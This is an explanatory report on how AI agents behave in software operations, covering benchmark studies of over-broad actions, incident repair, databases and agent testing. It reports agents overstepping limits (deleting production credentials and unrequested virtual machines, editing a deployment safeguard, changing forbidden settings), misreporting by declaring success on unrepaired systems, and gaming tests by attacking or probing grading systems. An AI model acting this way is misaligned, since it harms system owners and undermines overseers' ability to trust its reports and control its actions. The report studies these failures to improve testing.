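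The rate of over-broad actions also varied with the kind of system. On seven of the nine types of work, including tickets, code branches and build files, the agents took such actions in 14.4 to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Ji and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the shared control planes that these changes pass through. In the shop, an agent told to take one faulty checkout copy out of service might edit a routing rule that also governs the catalogue. The 77.2% figure is based on few tasks (the number of kinds is given as seven in one place and three in another), so the finding that the rate is higher is more reliable than the exact figure.

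These rates don't predict how often a company will have an incident. Three quarters of the prompts are deliberately vague about the target, and real engineers may write better ones. The simplified tasks leave out the documents and chat history that might show which database someone means. The oracle accepts only one right action per task, so it may penalise a defensible alternative. Four of the five configurations use Haiku 4.5 or Codex-5.1-mini, small models whose makers have since released more capable ones.

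### Doing more than the task required

Agents also overstep when they do the requested work and then go beyond it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a folder with two junk files, two project files and *.env.old*, the only copy of a set of production credentials. The user asks the agent to tidy the folder. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four coding tools the paper compared also deleted the credentials.

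One benchmark of agent overreach has 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs. In a hand-picked subset of 76 tasks, removing only the passage that stated what the user had permitted raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6. On the full benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the limits helps, but the benefit depends heavily on the task. A test that spells out the limits will therefore make an agent look safer than it is with ordinary requests.

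The framework, the software that runs the model and its tools, made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, makes it hard to recommend OpenHands on that basis. It tested 20 combinations of framework and model, and OpenHands with GLM-5 had the worst rate, at 57.2%. The framework accounted for 56% of the variation between combinations, the model for 21%, and the interaction between them for the rest. SNARE steers its runs towards tasks that provoke the agent under test, so its average of 19.51% over 10,000 runs is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. It also counts unrequested file changes that the earlier benchmark could miss. Even so, an operator can't assume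 that a framework that restrains one model will restrain another.

### Mistaking a live system for a test

The environment can be the hardest of the three gaps to notice, because engineers build staging to resemble production. In the shop, *orders-2023* has the same name and tables in staging and production, and the only visible difference may be one word in the server's address. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging.

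A model may also tend to assume that a live environment is a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model it released that September, notes that careless behaviour may come from models "mistakenly believing they are only in a toy environment". In the same month, Anthropic reported that during security tests its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A "production" label is therefore weak protection. If the agent's staging credentials do not work in production, it cannot delete the live orders by mistaking production for staging.

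### Do stronger models still overstep?

More capable models have not always been more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a case inside the company that resembles those in UnderSpecBench. A user authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The target was clear, but when GPT-5.6 Sol could not find those names where it looked, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped the processes running on them and deleted working copies of code, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

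OpenAI found that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It attributed such behaviour to eagerness to finish and to treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. It suspected that Sol's greater persistence partly explained the increase.

GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol when OpenAI tested them in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. Without a policy telling the models when to seek confirmation, Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. Of the newer results, this is the most comparable to UnderSpecBench, but the test covered tasks such as email, project management and sales, so Astra's 0.0% rate may not carry over to databases and routing rules.

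OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tool responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, against 73 of Sol's. Astra's rate was about one in 1,600, so a company that gave it 100 similar tasks a day could expect a flag roughly every 16 days. In one case, a user asked for an emergency deployment from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch, and Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. In another case, a staging application rejected a request to add test users, and Astra tried to write them directly into the database.

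A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI includes in the same report, shows that the wording of instructions still matters for a strong model. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which the internet appeared to be reachable by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it is uncertain how it would behave on a real network.

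### Training for restraint

A model rewarded only for finishing tasks will learn to guess instead of asking, since a question leaves the task unfinished. Ji and colleagues propose rewarding the model for asking when the target is missing and for acting when the instruction is complete, with a higher bar for broad or irreversible changes.

OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when a user edited files while the model was working. In training GPT-5.3-Codex, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. For GPT-5.6, it relied on training and dropped the cautionary prompts it had used before. The score for not overwriting protected work fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for Sol, while the score for both protecting the work and completing the task stayed at 0.44. Sol's treatment of the virtual machines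 suggests that learning to protect a user's edits does not teach a model to delete only what it was told to delete.

OpenAI trained Astra more broadly, including on acting with common sense. The better results are encouraging, but they do not show how much this training contributed, because OpenAI changed much else between the two models.

### Giving the agent a way to ask

How often an agent asks a clarifying question depends on both the model and the software it runs in. In UnderSpecBench, Haiku asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a trial run that changed nothing. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool. They recommend such a tool for every agent but did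 not test adding one to OpenCode.

The tool will not help if the model asks at the wrong moments. Agents asked more as the target became vaguer, perhaps because "which of these three databases?" is easy to ask. Danger alone prompted few extra questions. When the prompt described a larger blast radius, the rate at which Haiku asked questions in Claude Code rose only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

Models also ask when they have no need to. In a dialogue task in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), an untrained model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of further help. Training improved this. For coding agents, *CONTRA* (2026) uses a separate step, rather than the model's general judgement, to find questions whose answers would change the code and filter out the rest. It found more of the necessary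 questions than Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same model. Filtering matters because an agent that asks about everything is of little use as automation. OpenAI treats needless requests for confirmation as a fault in its own tests.

Questions also become less useful as the work goes on. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, varied when an agent on a long task received missing information. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its benefit after the first 10% of the run, while supplying missing inputs still helped until about halfway. Any clarification after the midpoint left the agent worse off than never asking. The best time for the shop's agent to ask is just after it has listed the databases, when it can name the candidates, and before it has changed any of them.

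A request for permission also needs an answer from a person. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. The software around the model should therefore hold the action until a person replies. If the engineer has gone home, *orders-2025* can stay where it is until morning, which costs one more night's storage.

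## How well do agents repair live systems?

An alarm gives an agent even less information than a vague instruction. If it shows only that the checkout is slow, the agent has to find the faulty component, choose a change and tell whether the change has worked. Researchers measure these skills by running an application with simulated users, breaking it in a known way and giving the agent access to it. In one such test in 2026, the best agents restored service in about three quarters of attempts. Agents did worse when researchers also checked whether the repair would last and whether the agent had changed anything it shouldn't have.

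### Ninety faults in SREGym

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems, ranging from a wrong network port to a failing disk. The agent can read metrics, logs and traces and run any Kubernetes command. It submits a written diagnosis and then repairs the system. A language model grades the diagnosis against a checklist of nine questions, and a program checks that the fault is gone and the application is healthy again.

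The May 2026 results cover two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and STRATUS, a research agent for SRE that several of SREGym's authors helped build. Each agent attempted every problem three times in a quiet environment and three times with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a container that crashes and recovers by itself. The table shows how results changed from quiet to noisy conditions.

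| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Noise worsened every agent's diagnoses because the agents tended to seize on the first plausible anomaly. In one problem, a shop's frontend was missing a required setting. STRATUS blamed another service's low memory limit, Claude Code blamed the tracing software, and neither agent inspected the frontend in any run. In another problem, someone had changed a database password. One agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but settled on a memory shortage.

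Mitigation held up better, partly because agents can repair a fault they have misunderstood. In quiet conditions, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 restored service in 78.5% of runs, but it both restored service and diagnosed the fault correctly in only 54.8%. About 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Some of these agents recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy, such as a restart, while others noticed that the problem persisted and tried something else. STRATUS averaged 3.8 mitigation attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

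The program that grades mitigation checks the final state of the system, so it doesn't count failed attempts along the way. On a live system, each of those attempts is a change that affects customers. A wrong diagnosis may not matter to an operator who wants the service back quickly, but it can do harm later if the agent keeps it on record and uses it to explain the next incident.

### A retry storm

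The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds missing from earlier benchmarks. In quiet conditions, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28.2% of the new ones. For STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 63.7% and 17.9%.

Some of the new problems are metastable failures, in which a system stays broken after the event that broke it has passed. One involves a hotel-booking application that receives 3,000 requests a second. Its services wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply from each other before retrying, up to 30 times. This works as long as replies are fast. When a brief shortage of processor time slows the replies, calls time out and the services retry them, which adds to the load and slows the replies further.

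If each attempt fails with probability $f$ and a caller retries up to $r$ times, one request leads on average to

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^r$$

attempts. When one attempt in ten fails, this is about 1.1. When every attempt fails, it is 31, so 3,000 requests a second can become 93,000. The shortage of processor time may last only moments, but by the time it ends the retries are enough to keep the service overloaded.

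In SREGym's metastable problems, a limit on processor time or memory also leaves the system with too little spare capacity to recover. The limit produces no error messages, so an agent can find it only by reading the configuration. According to Clark and colleagues, a full repair removes the limit and restarts the application to clear the accumulated work. The agents usually found the bad application settings but almost never the limit, and none explained how the two interacted. Some still restored service by correcting the settings and restarting. A restart is necessary here but only delays the trouble in the slow checkout, so an agent can't follow a simple rule about restarts.

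The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 13 new problems, each run three times. Claude Code's combined score on these problems rose from 28.2% to 48.7% when noise was present, but the increase is more likely due to chance than to a benefit of noise.

### Two gates in Incident-Arena

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models with a stricter definition of success. The researchers wrote 20 tasks by hand, 13 on a chat application modelled on Slack, six on business software and one on software for online shops. An agent has an hour, can read the telemetry, and can change only what its narrow permissions allow. The researchers ran ten models on each task three times at every available reasoning-effort setting, for a total of 3,000 trials.

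A repair must pass two gates, neither of which relies on a language model's judgement. The outcome gate measures errors, response times and completed requests during three minutes of new traffic after the agent finishes. The safety gate checks for problems those measurements can miss. The program restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds, then checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only permitted settings. For example, an agent in the shop could bring response times back to normal by discarding the waiting orders, which would pass the outcome gate but is meant to fail the safety gate.

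The agent restored service well enough to pass the outcome gate in 2,129 trials (71%), but it passed both the outcome gate and the safety gate in only 1,139 (38%). Checking only whether the service was working again would have nearly doubled the apparent success rate.

The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high effort setting, passed 64.3% of its trials according to the paper's abstract, although other parts of the paper give 60% and 65%. Averaged over all effort settings, Astra passed 59.0% (95% interval 43 to 74%) and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0% (39 to 69%). With only 20 tasks, the test can't show which is better. Both did much better than older models from the same companies, GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3%) and Claude Opus 5 (35.7%).

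Astra was also fairly consistent. If every task were equally hard for it, a 59% success rate would give it about a 7% chance of passing the same task five times in a row. The actual figure is 32.8%, because Astra nearly always passes some tasks and never passes others. Models also differ in which faults they repair well. On a chat task with three simultaneous faults, Opus 5.5 passed 87% of trials and Astra passed none. On a task where the only fault was a badly sized connection pool, Astra passed 87% and Opus 5.5 passed 20%. The overall scores would not have predicted these differences, so operators would need to test an agent on faults like their own before deciding which kinds to give it.

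### How the repairs failed

Fu and colleagues sorted the failed trials by what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The fault, or damage it had caused, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that was not on the permitted list | 448 |
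| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 |

These classes overlap because an agent can both change a forbidden setting and declare success too early. The counts therefore add up to 3,112, although Fu and colleagues classified only 1,948 failures. The paper's gate results imply a slightly different total, 1,861, so the smaller breakdowns are approximate.

Repairs that don't last are easy to miss in operation. Kubernetes creates each new container from a stored specification. If an agent enlarges the shop's connection pool inside a running checkout container but doesn't change the specification, the checkout recovers at once. The next restart, perhaps days later, returns the pool to 5, and by then nobody links the problem to the earlier incident.

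Most of the changes outside the permitted list had little to do with the fault. Of the 439 trials with such changes and a detailed record, the agent changed a different part of the system in 261 and protected settings of the database server in 51. In another 57, it chose the right setting but changed it too much. Ji and colleagues found similar oversteps when instructions were vague, but here the agents were responding to a fault.

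Agents also stopped after finding part of the problem. In 595 trials of the twelve tasks with more than one fault, the agent made some of the necessary changes. It declared the work complete in 549 of these trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. An agent that corrects a real fault and sees some improvement has good reason to declare the work complete, so this mistake is hard to notice from its report.

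### Declaring success too soon

For each task, Fu and colleagues had a reference repair that they knew would pass. In 1,638 trials, the agent made every change in the reference repair, usually within minutes, but only 59% of these trials passed.

In 340 of the 672 failures, the agent had met all the safety conditions but the service had not recovered. Sometimes the agent declared success while a queue was still draining or a restart was in progress. More often, the fault had already caused a backlog or duplicate records, and removing the fault did not clear them. Most of these systems stayed outside their limits throughout the three minutes of measurement, so a slightly longer wait would not have helped. In the shop, customers might have placed the same order twice during the slowdown. Restoring the pool to 50 connections would speed up the checkout, but someone would still have to find the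 duplicate orders and refund them.

Another 329 of these trials failed a safety check. In 145 of them, the agent moved a maintenance job from one unsafe busy time to another. In 38, it fixed a connection pool and then raised its size above the permitted maximum.

Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that kept changing things. Those that declared success within two minutes of the last correct change passed 71.7% of the time, and those that took ten minutes or more passed 18.6%. Fu and colleagues conclude that an agent should test its repair under load and then leave it alone. The same pattern appeared within 11 of the 12 tasks they could compare, so it does not arise only because harder tasks take longer. But it may arise partly because some trials were already going badly, and an agent that can see the service still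 has problems has a reason to keep working.

A smaller experiment shows that an agent can test its repair and still wrongly report success. Fu and colleagues altered one task so that an outside process, which the agent could not reach, restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent still reported the fault as resolved. Each time, it had tested the database with a write, which succeeded because it fell in the short gap before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, the same agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 trials. One successful write was good evidence of a repair only in the unaltered task, and the agent could not tell which task it faced without testing for longer.

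Even at the highest effort setting, agents failed more than half of their trials on average. Across the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The uncertainty range for the change in pass rate runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8. The pass rate rose 9.7 points on tasks with several faults and fell 3.1 points on tasks with one, so extra effort may help an agent find a second fault, but 20 tasks are too few to be sure.

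More steps do not guarantee a better diagnosis. In ITBench-AA, a diagnosis test that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in May 2026, agents search recorded data and lose points for blaming components that were not the root cause. Claude Opus 4.7 led the ranking on Hugging Face with 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average and scored 30%, while Gemma 4 31B took 58 and scored 37%. Because these are different models, this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of effort than a test that varies the effort setting within one model. Still, it suggests that operators should not treat a long investigation as a sign of a sound one.

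### A correct diagnosis followed by a wrong action

An agent that knows what is broken may still choose the wrong repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) presents R2Act, a benchmark that tests diagnosis and choice of repair separately. The researchers caused 302 incidents in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop with services for the cart, checkout and payments. For each incident, a model received logs, metrics and other records. It had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose an operation, such as a restart or a configuration rollback, and a target for it. The researchers had decided in advance which plans were valid.

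With retrieved reference material, the strongest models named the right service in 91.4 to 99.7% of incidents, but their repair plans were valid in only 36.8 to 60.3%. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, they chose an invalid plan in 39.5 to 62.0% of cases. Without the retrieved material, that range rose to 59.1 to 75.3%.

As a control, Qi and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that assigns one operation to each type of fault, such as adding copies of a service when its processors are overloaded. When they gave the rule the correct diagnosis, 59.9% of its plans were valid. The best language model did about as well, with 60.5% valid plans on the incidents it had diagnosed correctly.

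Difficulty depended heavily on the type of fault. All five models produced valid plans for every processor overload, which is fixed by adding capacity, but none did for any of the 96 DNS faults. Restarting a service that cannot find another service's address will not help, because the fault is in the name lookup. The models often identified DNS as the problem but still failed to give a complete repair.

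These results probably overstate how often a wrong action would follow. About 30% of the invalid plans named a plausible operation but were incomplete by the benchmark's standard, and a person or a tool might have filled in the missing part. Qi and colleagues also ran the plans of one model, Qwen, on a live copy of the shop. All 146 of its valid plans restored service, but the published results count a recovery only if the plan was valid, so they do not show how many of the 156 rejected plans might have worked.

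Qi and colleagues created their faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that deliberately disrupts running systems. Clark and colleagues object to such tools in other benchmarks because the real remedy is to switch the tool off. They built SREGym's faults into the system instead. In SREGym, agents with a correct diagnosis still failed at mitigation in 11 to 32% of runs, a much smaller gap between diagnosis and mitigation than in R2Act. SREGym's agents could watch the effect of a change and try again, while the models in R2Act had to commit to one plan.

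So the size of the gap depends on the test, but both studies found one.

### Agents and database administrators

Databases deserve separate attention because they hold data that a shop cannot replace. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) created 106 faults in running databases that use PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database system, and compared eight automated systems with human database administrators. A system or administrator achieves a "Safe Pass" by restoring the database without breaking the scenario's safety constraints.

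The best automated system achieved a Safe Pass in 19 of 106 scenarios (17.9%), while the human reference achieved one in 99 (93.4%). Over all 848 automated runs, the systems diagnosed 32.7% of the faults correctly, repaired 19.6% and repaired 12.4% safely, so more than a third of the successful repairs were unsafe. The Safe Pass rate fell from 19.6% on easy scenarios to 7.6% on hard ones.

The human figure depends on how many administrators took part, how well they knew the test databases, and how long they had. A specialist with time to think will do better than a generalist woken by an alarm at 3 a.m., and an agent would often replace the generalist. Each automated system ran only once per scenario, so its score also partly reflects luck. These factors could change the comparison considerably, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

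Chen and colleagues published their results in July 2026, and their two specialised database agents ran on GPT-5.5. In November, *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 454 database faults, some reconstructed from real incidents at a company. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 56.24 out of 100, and most other agents scored below 45.

Astra's 56 points are not a success rate but a score that combines the speed of the database's normal work after the repair with a language model's grade for the agent's report on the cause, the evidence, the proposed repair and its safety. An agent can therefore earn points for a good report even if the database is still slow. Zhao and colleagues also picked the harder cases for their test set, based on how a reference agent had performed. Astra's score therefore can't be compared with the administrators' 93.4%, and it doesn't show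 that the gap has closed.

The agents in DBA-Bench failed to make a safe repair more than four times in five, and a bad repair does the most damage in the database. The shop therefore has a reason to treat its database differently from its checkout service.

### Production use and time saved

There is much less evidence from real operation. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) surveyed 1,794 studies of the reliability and scalability of cloud and related systems, using a language model to screen and classify them. Of the 1,003 studies whose type of evidence was clear, 15.8% used production data or a production deployment. The rest used prototypes, test systems or simulations. The survey covers every kind of reliability work, and agents are a small part of it. Balasubramanian lists dependable operation by agents among the main gaps.

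Most published information about the time agents save comes from the companies that sell them. For example, Microsoft estimates that an engineer takes 15 minutes to investigate and repair a problem, but this leaves out what happens when the agent fails and the engineer has to start late, on a system the agent has already changed.

A simple calculation includes those cases. Let $T$ be the time an engineer would need alone, $t$ the time the agent takes, $p$ the chance that its repair works, and $d$ the extra time needed to undo a failed repair. If the engineer starts only after the agent has failed, the agent saves time on average when

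$$pT > t + (1 - p)\,d$$

In SREGym's quiet condition, Codex took about 6.3 minutes on average and succeeded 63.7% of the time. If an engineer would need 30 minutes for the same repair, trying the agent first saves time as long as a failed attempt adds less than about 35 minutes, on average, to the engineer's 30. Most failed repairs may add very little, since undoing a restart or a small edit is quick, but recovering DataTalks.Club's database took about 24 hours. If one failed repair in 40 were that bad, those failures alone would add 36 minutes to the average and cancel the saving, even without counting lost orders.

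Companies that sell these agents have begun to use outside tests. According to Clark and colleagues, SREGym played a part in the releases of two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's model Scout 1.0. Results from a shared test are easier to compare than customer stories, although a company can still choose which results to publish.

Benchmark scores may also underestimate what an agent can do inside a company, because the agents in these tests have no record of earlier incidents, no colleague to ask and no notes on why limits were set where they are. Fu and colleagues also gave their agents as little information as possible and blocked their access to sites that host source code. An agent that could look up the shop's deployment from that afternoon might find the undersized pool immediately.

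Real operation is also harder than most benchmarks, which present one incident at a time, restore the system afterwards, and tell the agent that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) describes a test closer to an engineer's shift, in which faults keep arriving in the same running system and the agent has to work out which alerts belong to the same problem. The faults continue even after the agent uses up its allowance for one round of work. An agent's earlier changes also remain in such a system, so a careless repair can cause a later incident.

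An operator can collect better evidence than most published reports contain by recording every incident in which the agent acted, including those an engineer had to take over, and by rechecking each repair after the next restart.

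## How should an agent be tested, and how much testing is enough?

Records of live incidents are the best evidence about an agent, but an operator can collect them only by letting the agent change the live system. Testing should therefore start where mistakes are harmless and approach production in steps. The operator first replays old incidents, then injects faults into a copy of the system, then runs the agent for hours while faults keep arriving. The agent then moves to shadow operation, where it watches the live system and proposes changes but makes none, and finally to limited live use. A test programme of practical size can rule out frequent unsafe changes, but not rare ones.

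### Replaying old incidents

In a replay, the agent receives the telemetry from a past incident, names the cause and proposes a repair. The shop could replay its slow-checkout incident hundreds of times at little expense, and every candidate agent would see the same evidence. Replays quickly eliminate agents that can't diagnose incidents. They can also reveal correct diagnoses that have weak support. On Cloud-OpsBench, which uses recorded snapshots of Kubernetes systems, diagnostic accuracy was 0.76 but the "evidence-closure rate" was only 0.38, which Fu and colleagues interpret as a sign that diagnoses often lack grounding.

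A recorded incident doesn't change in response to what the agent does, so if the agent proposes restarting the checkout, the test can't show whether the queue would have grown back. The reference answer usually comes from the engineers' incident report, which may be wrong. An agent that can search the company's documents may also find that report and copy it.

### Breaking a copy on purpose

Engineers need a running system to see what a repair does. They can build a copy of the shop, cut its connection pool to 5, send the copy simulated evening traffic and let the agent attempt a repair. SREGym and Incident-Arena test agents this way.

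*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a wider range of systems, including physical servers and storage clusters. It gave 18 combinations of model and coding tool three attempts at each of 12 tasks, and rebuilt the environment before every attempt. The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, averaged 89.2% with partial credit, but only 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) were perfect.

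The individual checks show what the agents left undone.

| What the check tested | Checks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The service works again | 1,395 | 91.5% |
| The repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 162 | 80.9% |
| No leftovers from the fault or the repair remain | 486 | 38.9% |

The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it doesn't describe agents in general. In one, taken from a real incident at a university computing centre, agents often got the service running but left behind a marker showing the incident as still open. Only one of 54 checks for that marker passed. In the other, what they left behind included outdated limits in a job scheduler, which could cause trouble later.

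Some agents did damage while investigating. One task was to recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes not yet copied into the main file. Opening the database before saving a copy of the log can trigger an automatic clean-up that discards those changes. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. A test that replays recordings would have missed it, because reading a recording doesn't delete any data.

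Fault injection covers only the faults that someone thought of, and a copy of the production system rarely has the same data or traffic. The agent may also recognise that the copy is a test and behave differently than it would in production.

### Sixty faults in an hour

In *SRE-Marathon*, about 60 faults arrive in the same running system within an hour, and on average about six are active at once. Some arrive as ordinary-looking code changes that pass the service's own tests. The researchers remove each fault after four to twelve minutes. The agent runs every two minutes, reads the alerts so far and its own notes, and has 110 seconds to act.

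An agent earns a third of the credit for a fault by linking it to its alerts, another third by also naming the faulty service and the exact cause, and the final third by repairing the fault in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, almost entirely from the first two parts. A fixed-rule script with no language model had the highest repair rate, at 2.4% of faults.

The researchers also ran each schedule of faults with nobody intervening, to see whether customers would have been better off without the agent. Compared with no intervention, OpenAI's Codex left customers with 32% more failed or slow requests when it used the model Kimi K2.5 and 14% fewer when it used GPT-5.6 Luna.

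These conditions are harsher than a normal shift, and both models are inexpensive. The agent gets only about two chances to repair a fault that lasts four minutes. In easier runs, where faults stayed until the end, one simple agent repaired 50% of them when there were five and 18.3% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full marathon. Those runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop. Luck also affects results, and the same agent scored between 7.3 and 20.1 on three different schedules for one application. An operator should therefore treat a long run as a single sample, however many faults it contains.

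### Watching the live system, then changing a little of it

In shadow operation, the agent receives alarms from the live system, both true and false, in their actual proportions. The agent's credentials should be read-only. Published results on this stage are hard to find, so the case for shadow operation rests mostly on reasoning.

The main weakness of shadow operation is that nobody sees what the agent's change would have done. Engineers can compare its proposal with their own repair, but a different repair may also be good, and both may be wrong even when they match. Testing the proposal in a copy of the system gives better evidence. The engineers should also choose their repair before they read the agent's, or the comparison will partly measure how persuasive the agent is. Shadow operation is also slow, since a team with two incidents a week collects about a hundred cases in a year.

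In limited live use, the agent makes one kind of change to one service, perhaps with an engineer's approval. Only this stage shows how its changes actually affect customers. The operator should count a dangerous proposal as a failure even if the engineer rejects it, because the engineer may be less alert next time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening authority one class of action at a time, without carrying evidence over between classes. Under that rule, 500 successful changes to connection pools would not justify letting the agent edit routing rules.

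### What a sound oracle checks

Every stage of testing needs an oracle, which is a way to judge whether the agent passed, and even a large test is worthless if its oracle is weak. For the slow checkout, the oracle should include at least these checks.

| Check | In the shop | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery under load | Keep sending 60 orders a second after the repair | A restart that only empties the queue |
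| Persistence | Restart the checkout and read the pool size again | A change made only inside a running container |
| Collateral damage | Compare data and settings with a snapshot from before the repair | Lost orders or an altered routing rule |
| Restraint | Raise an alarm when nothing is wrong | A needless repair |
| Resistance to gaming | Keep the checks where the agent can't read or change them | An edited health check |

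The load check has to last long enough to expose a useless repair. After a restart alone, the queue grows by 10 orders a second and the checkout serves 50 a second, so a customer who arrives after *t* seconds waits *t*/5 seconds. If the shop tolerates a wait of 10 seconds, any check shorter than 50 seconds will pass the restart.

Fu and colleagues compared 13 benchmarks, including their own Incident-Arena, and found that only Incident-Arena and InfraBench explicitly recheck repairs after a restart or a set period. They also tested their oracle on each of their 20 tasks, requiring it to pass a known good repair and fail an agent that did nothing. An operator could also check that the oracle rejects a deliberately bad repair, such as discarding the waiting orders.

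### When nothing is wrong

A test in which every alarm is real rewards an agent for always changing something. ORCA-bench, a 2026 diagnosis test by Gong and colleagues, includes control tasks with no fault. Fu and colleagues report that these make up 195 of its 1,079 tasks, and that no other benchmark in their comparison fully included such cases. Incident-Arena has no fault-free controls.

These controls matter because models sometimes invent causes. Across all of ORCA-bench, the weakest model gave an implausible, made-up root cause in 40% of its reports. But agents in ORCA-bench only read recorded telemetry, so the controls can show whether an agent reports a fault that isn't there, but not whether it would then try to repair a healthy system.

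Suppose the shop gets 20 alarms a day and 15 of them are false. An agent that makes a change after one false alarm in ten will make about ten needless changes a week. Each could break something, and tests containing only real faults would miss them all. The operator can copy false alarms from the shop's history into the tests and require the agent to leave the system unchanged.

### Agents that game the test

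An agent can also pass a test by attacking the system that grades it. An early version of Incident-Arena left out the instructions for submitting a repair. Claude Opus 5 found a way to run its own code on the grading machine and attacked that machine instead of completing the task.

In InfraBench, a review of 16,511 recorded commands flagged 27, and 22 of those probed the grading system. Most only looked for the tests, but one combination of model and tool ran the grading script and read the files containing its scores, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Gao and colleagues left these attempts in their results, so some scores may be too high. Logs were missing for some attempts, so there may have been more such commands.

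A language model's judgment doesn't settle whether an agent cheated, because models can disagree widely. When Fu and colleagues had several models judge the same 2,272 trials, GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3% as at least suspicious and Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0%. It is safer to keep the grader on a separate machine that the agent has no permission to access, and to have people read a sample of the logs.

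### Average success and consistency

Two agents with the same average success rate can pose very different risks. Suppose the shop has ten equally common kinds of fault. One agent always repairs nine kinds and never repairs the tenth. Another has a 90% chance of repairing any fault, whatever its kind. Both succeed 90% of the time, but the second has only about a 35% chance of repairing ten faults in a row. If the operator sends the tenth kind to an engineer, the first agent will repair every fault it receives.

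Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference. They run each of *T* tasks several times and record the share of successes on each. If $s_t$ is that share for task *t*, their consistency score is equivalent to

$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\,(1 - s_t)$$

The score is 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. In the shop, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. An agent that always fails would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

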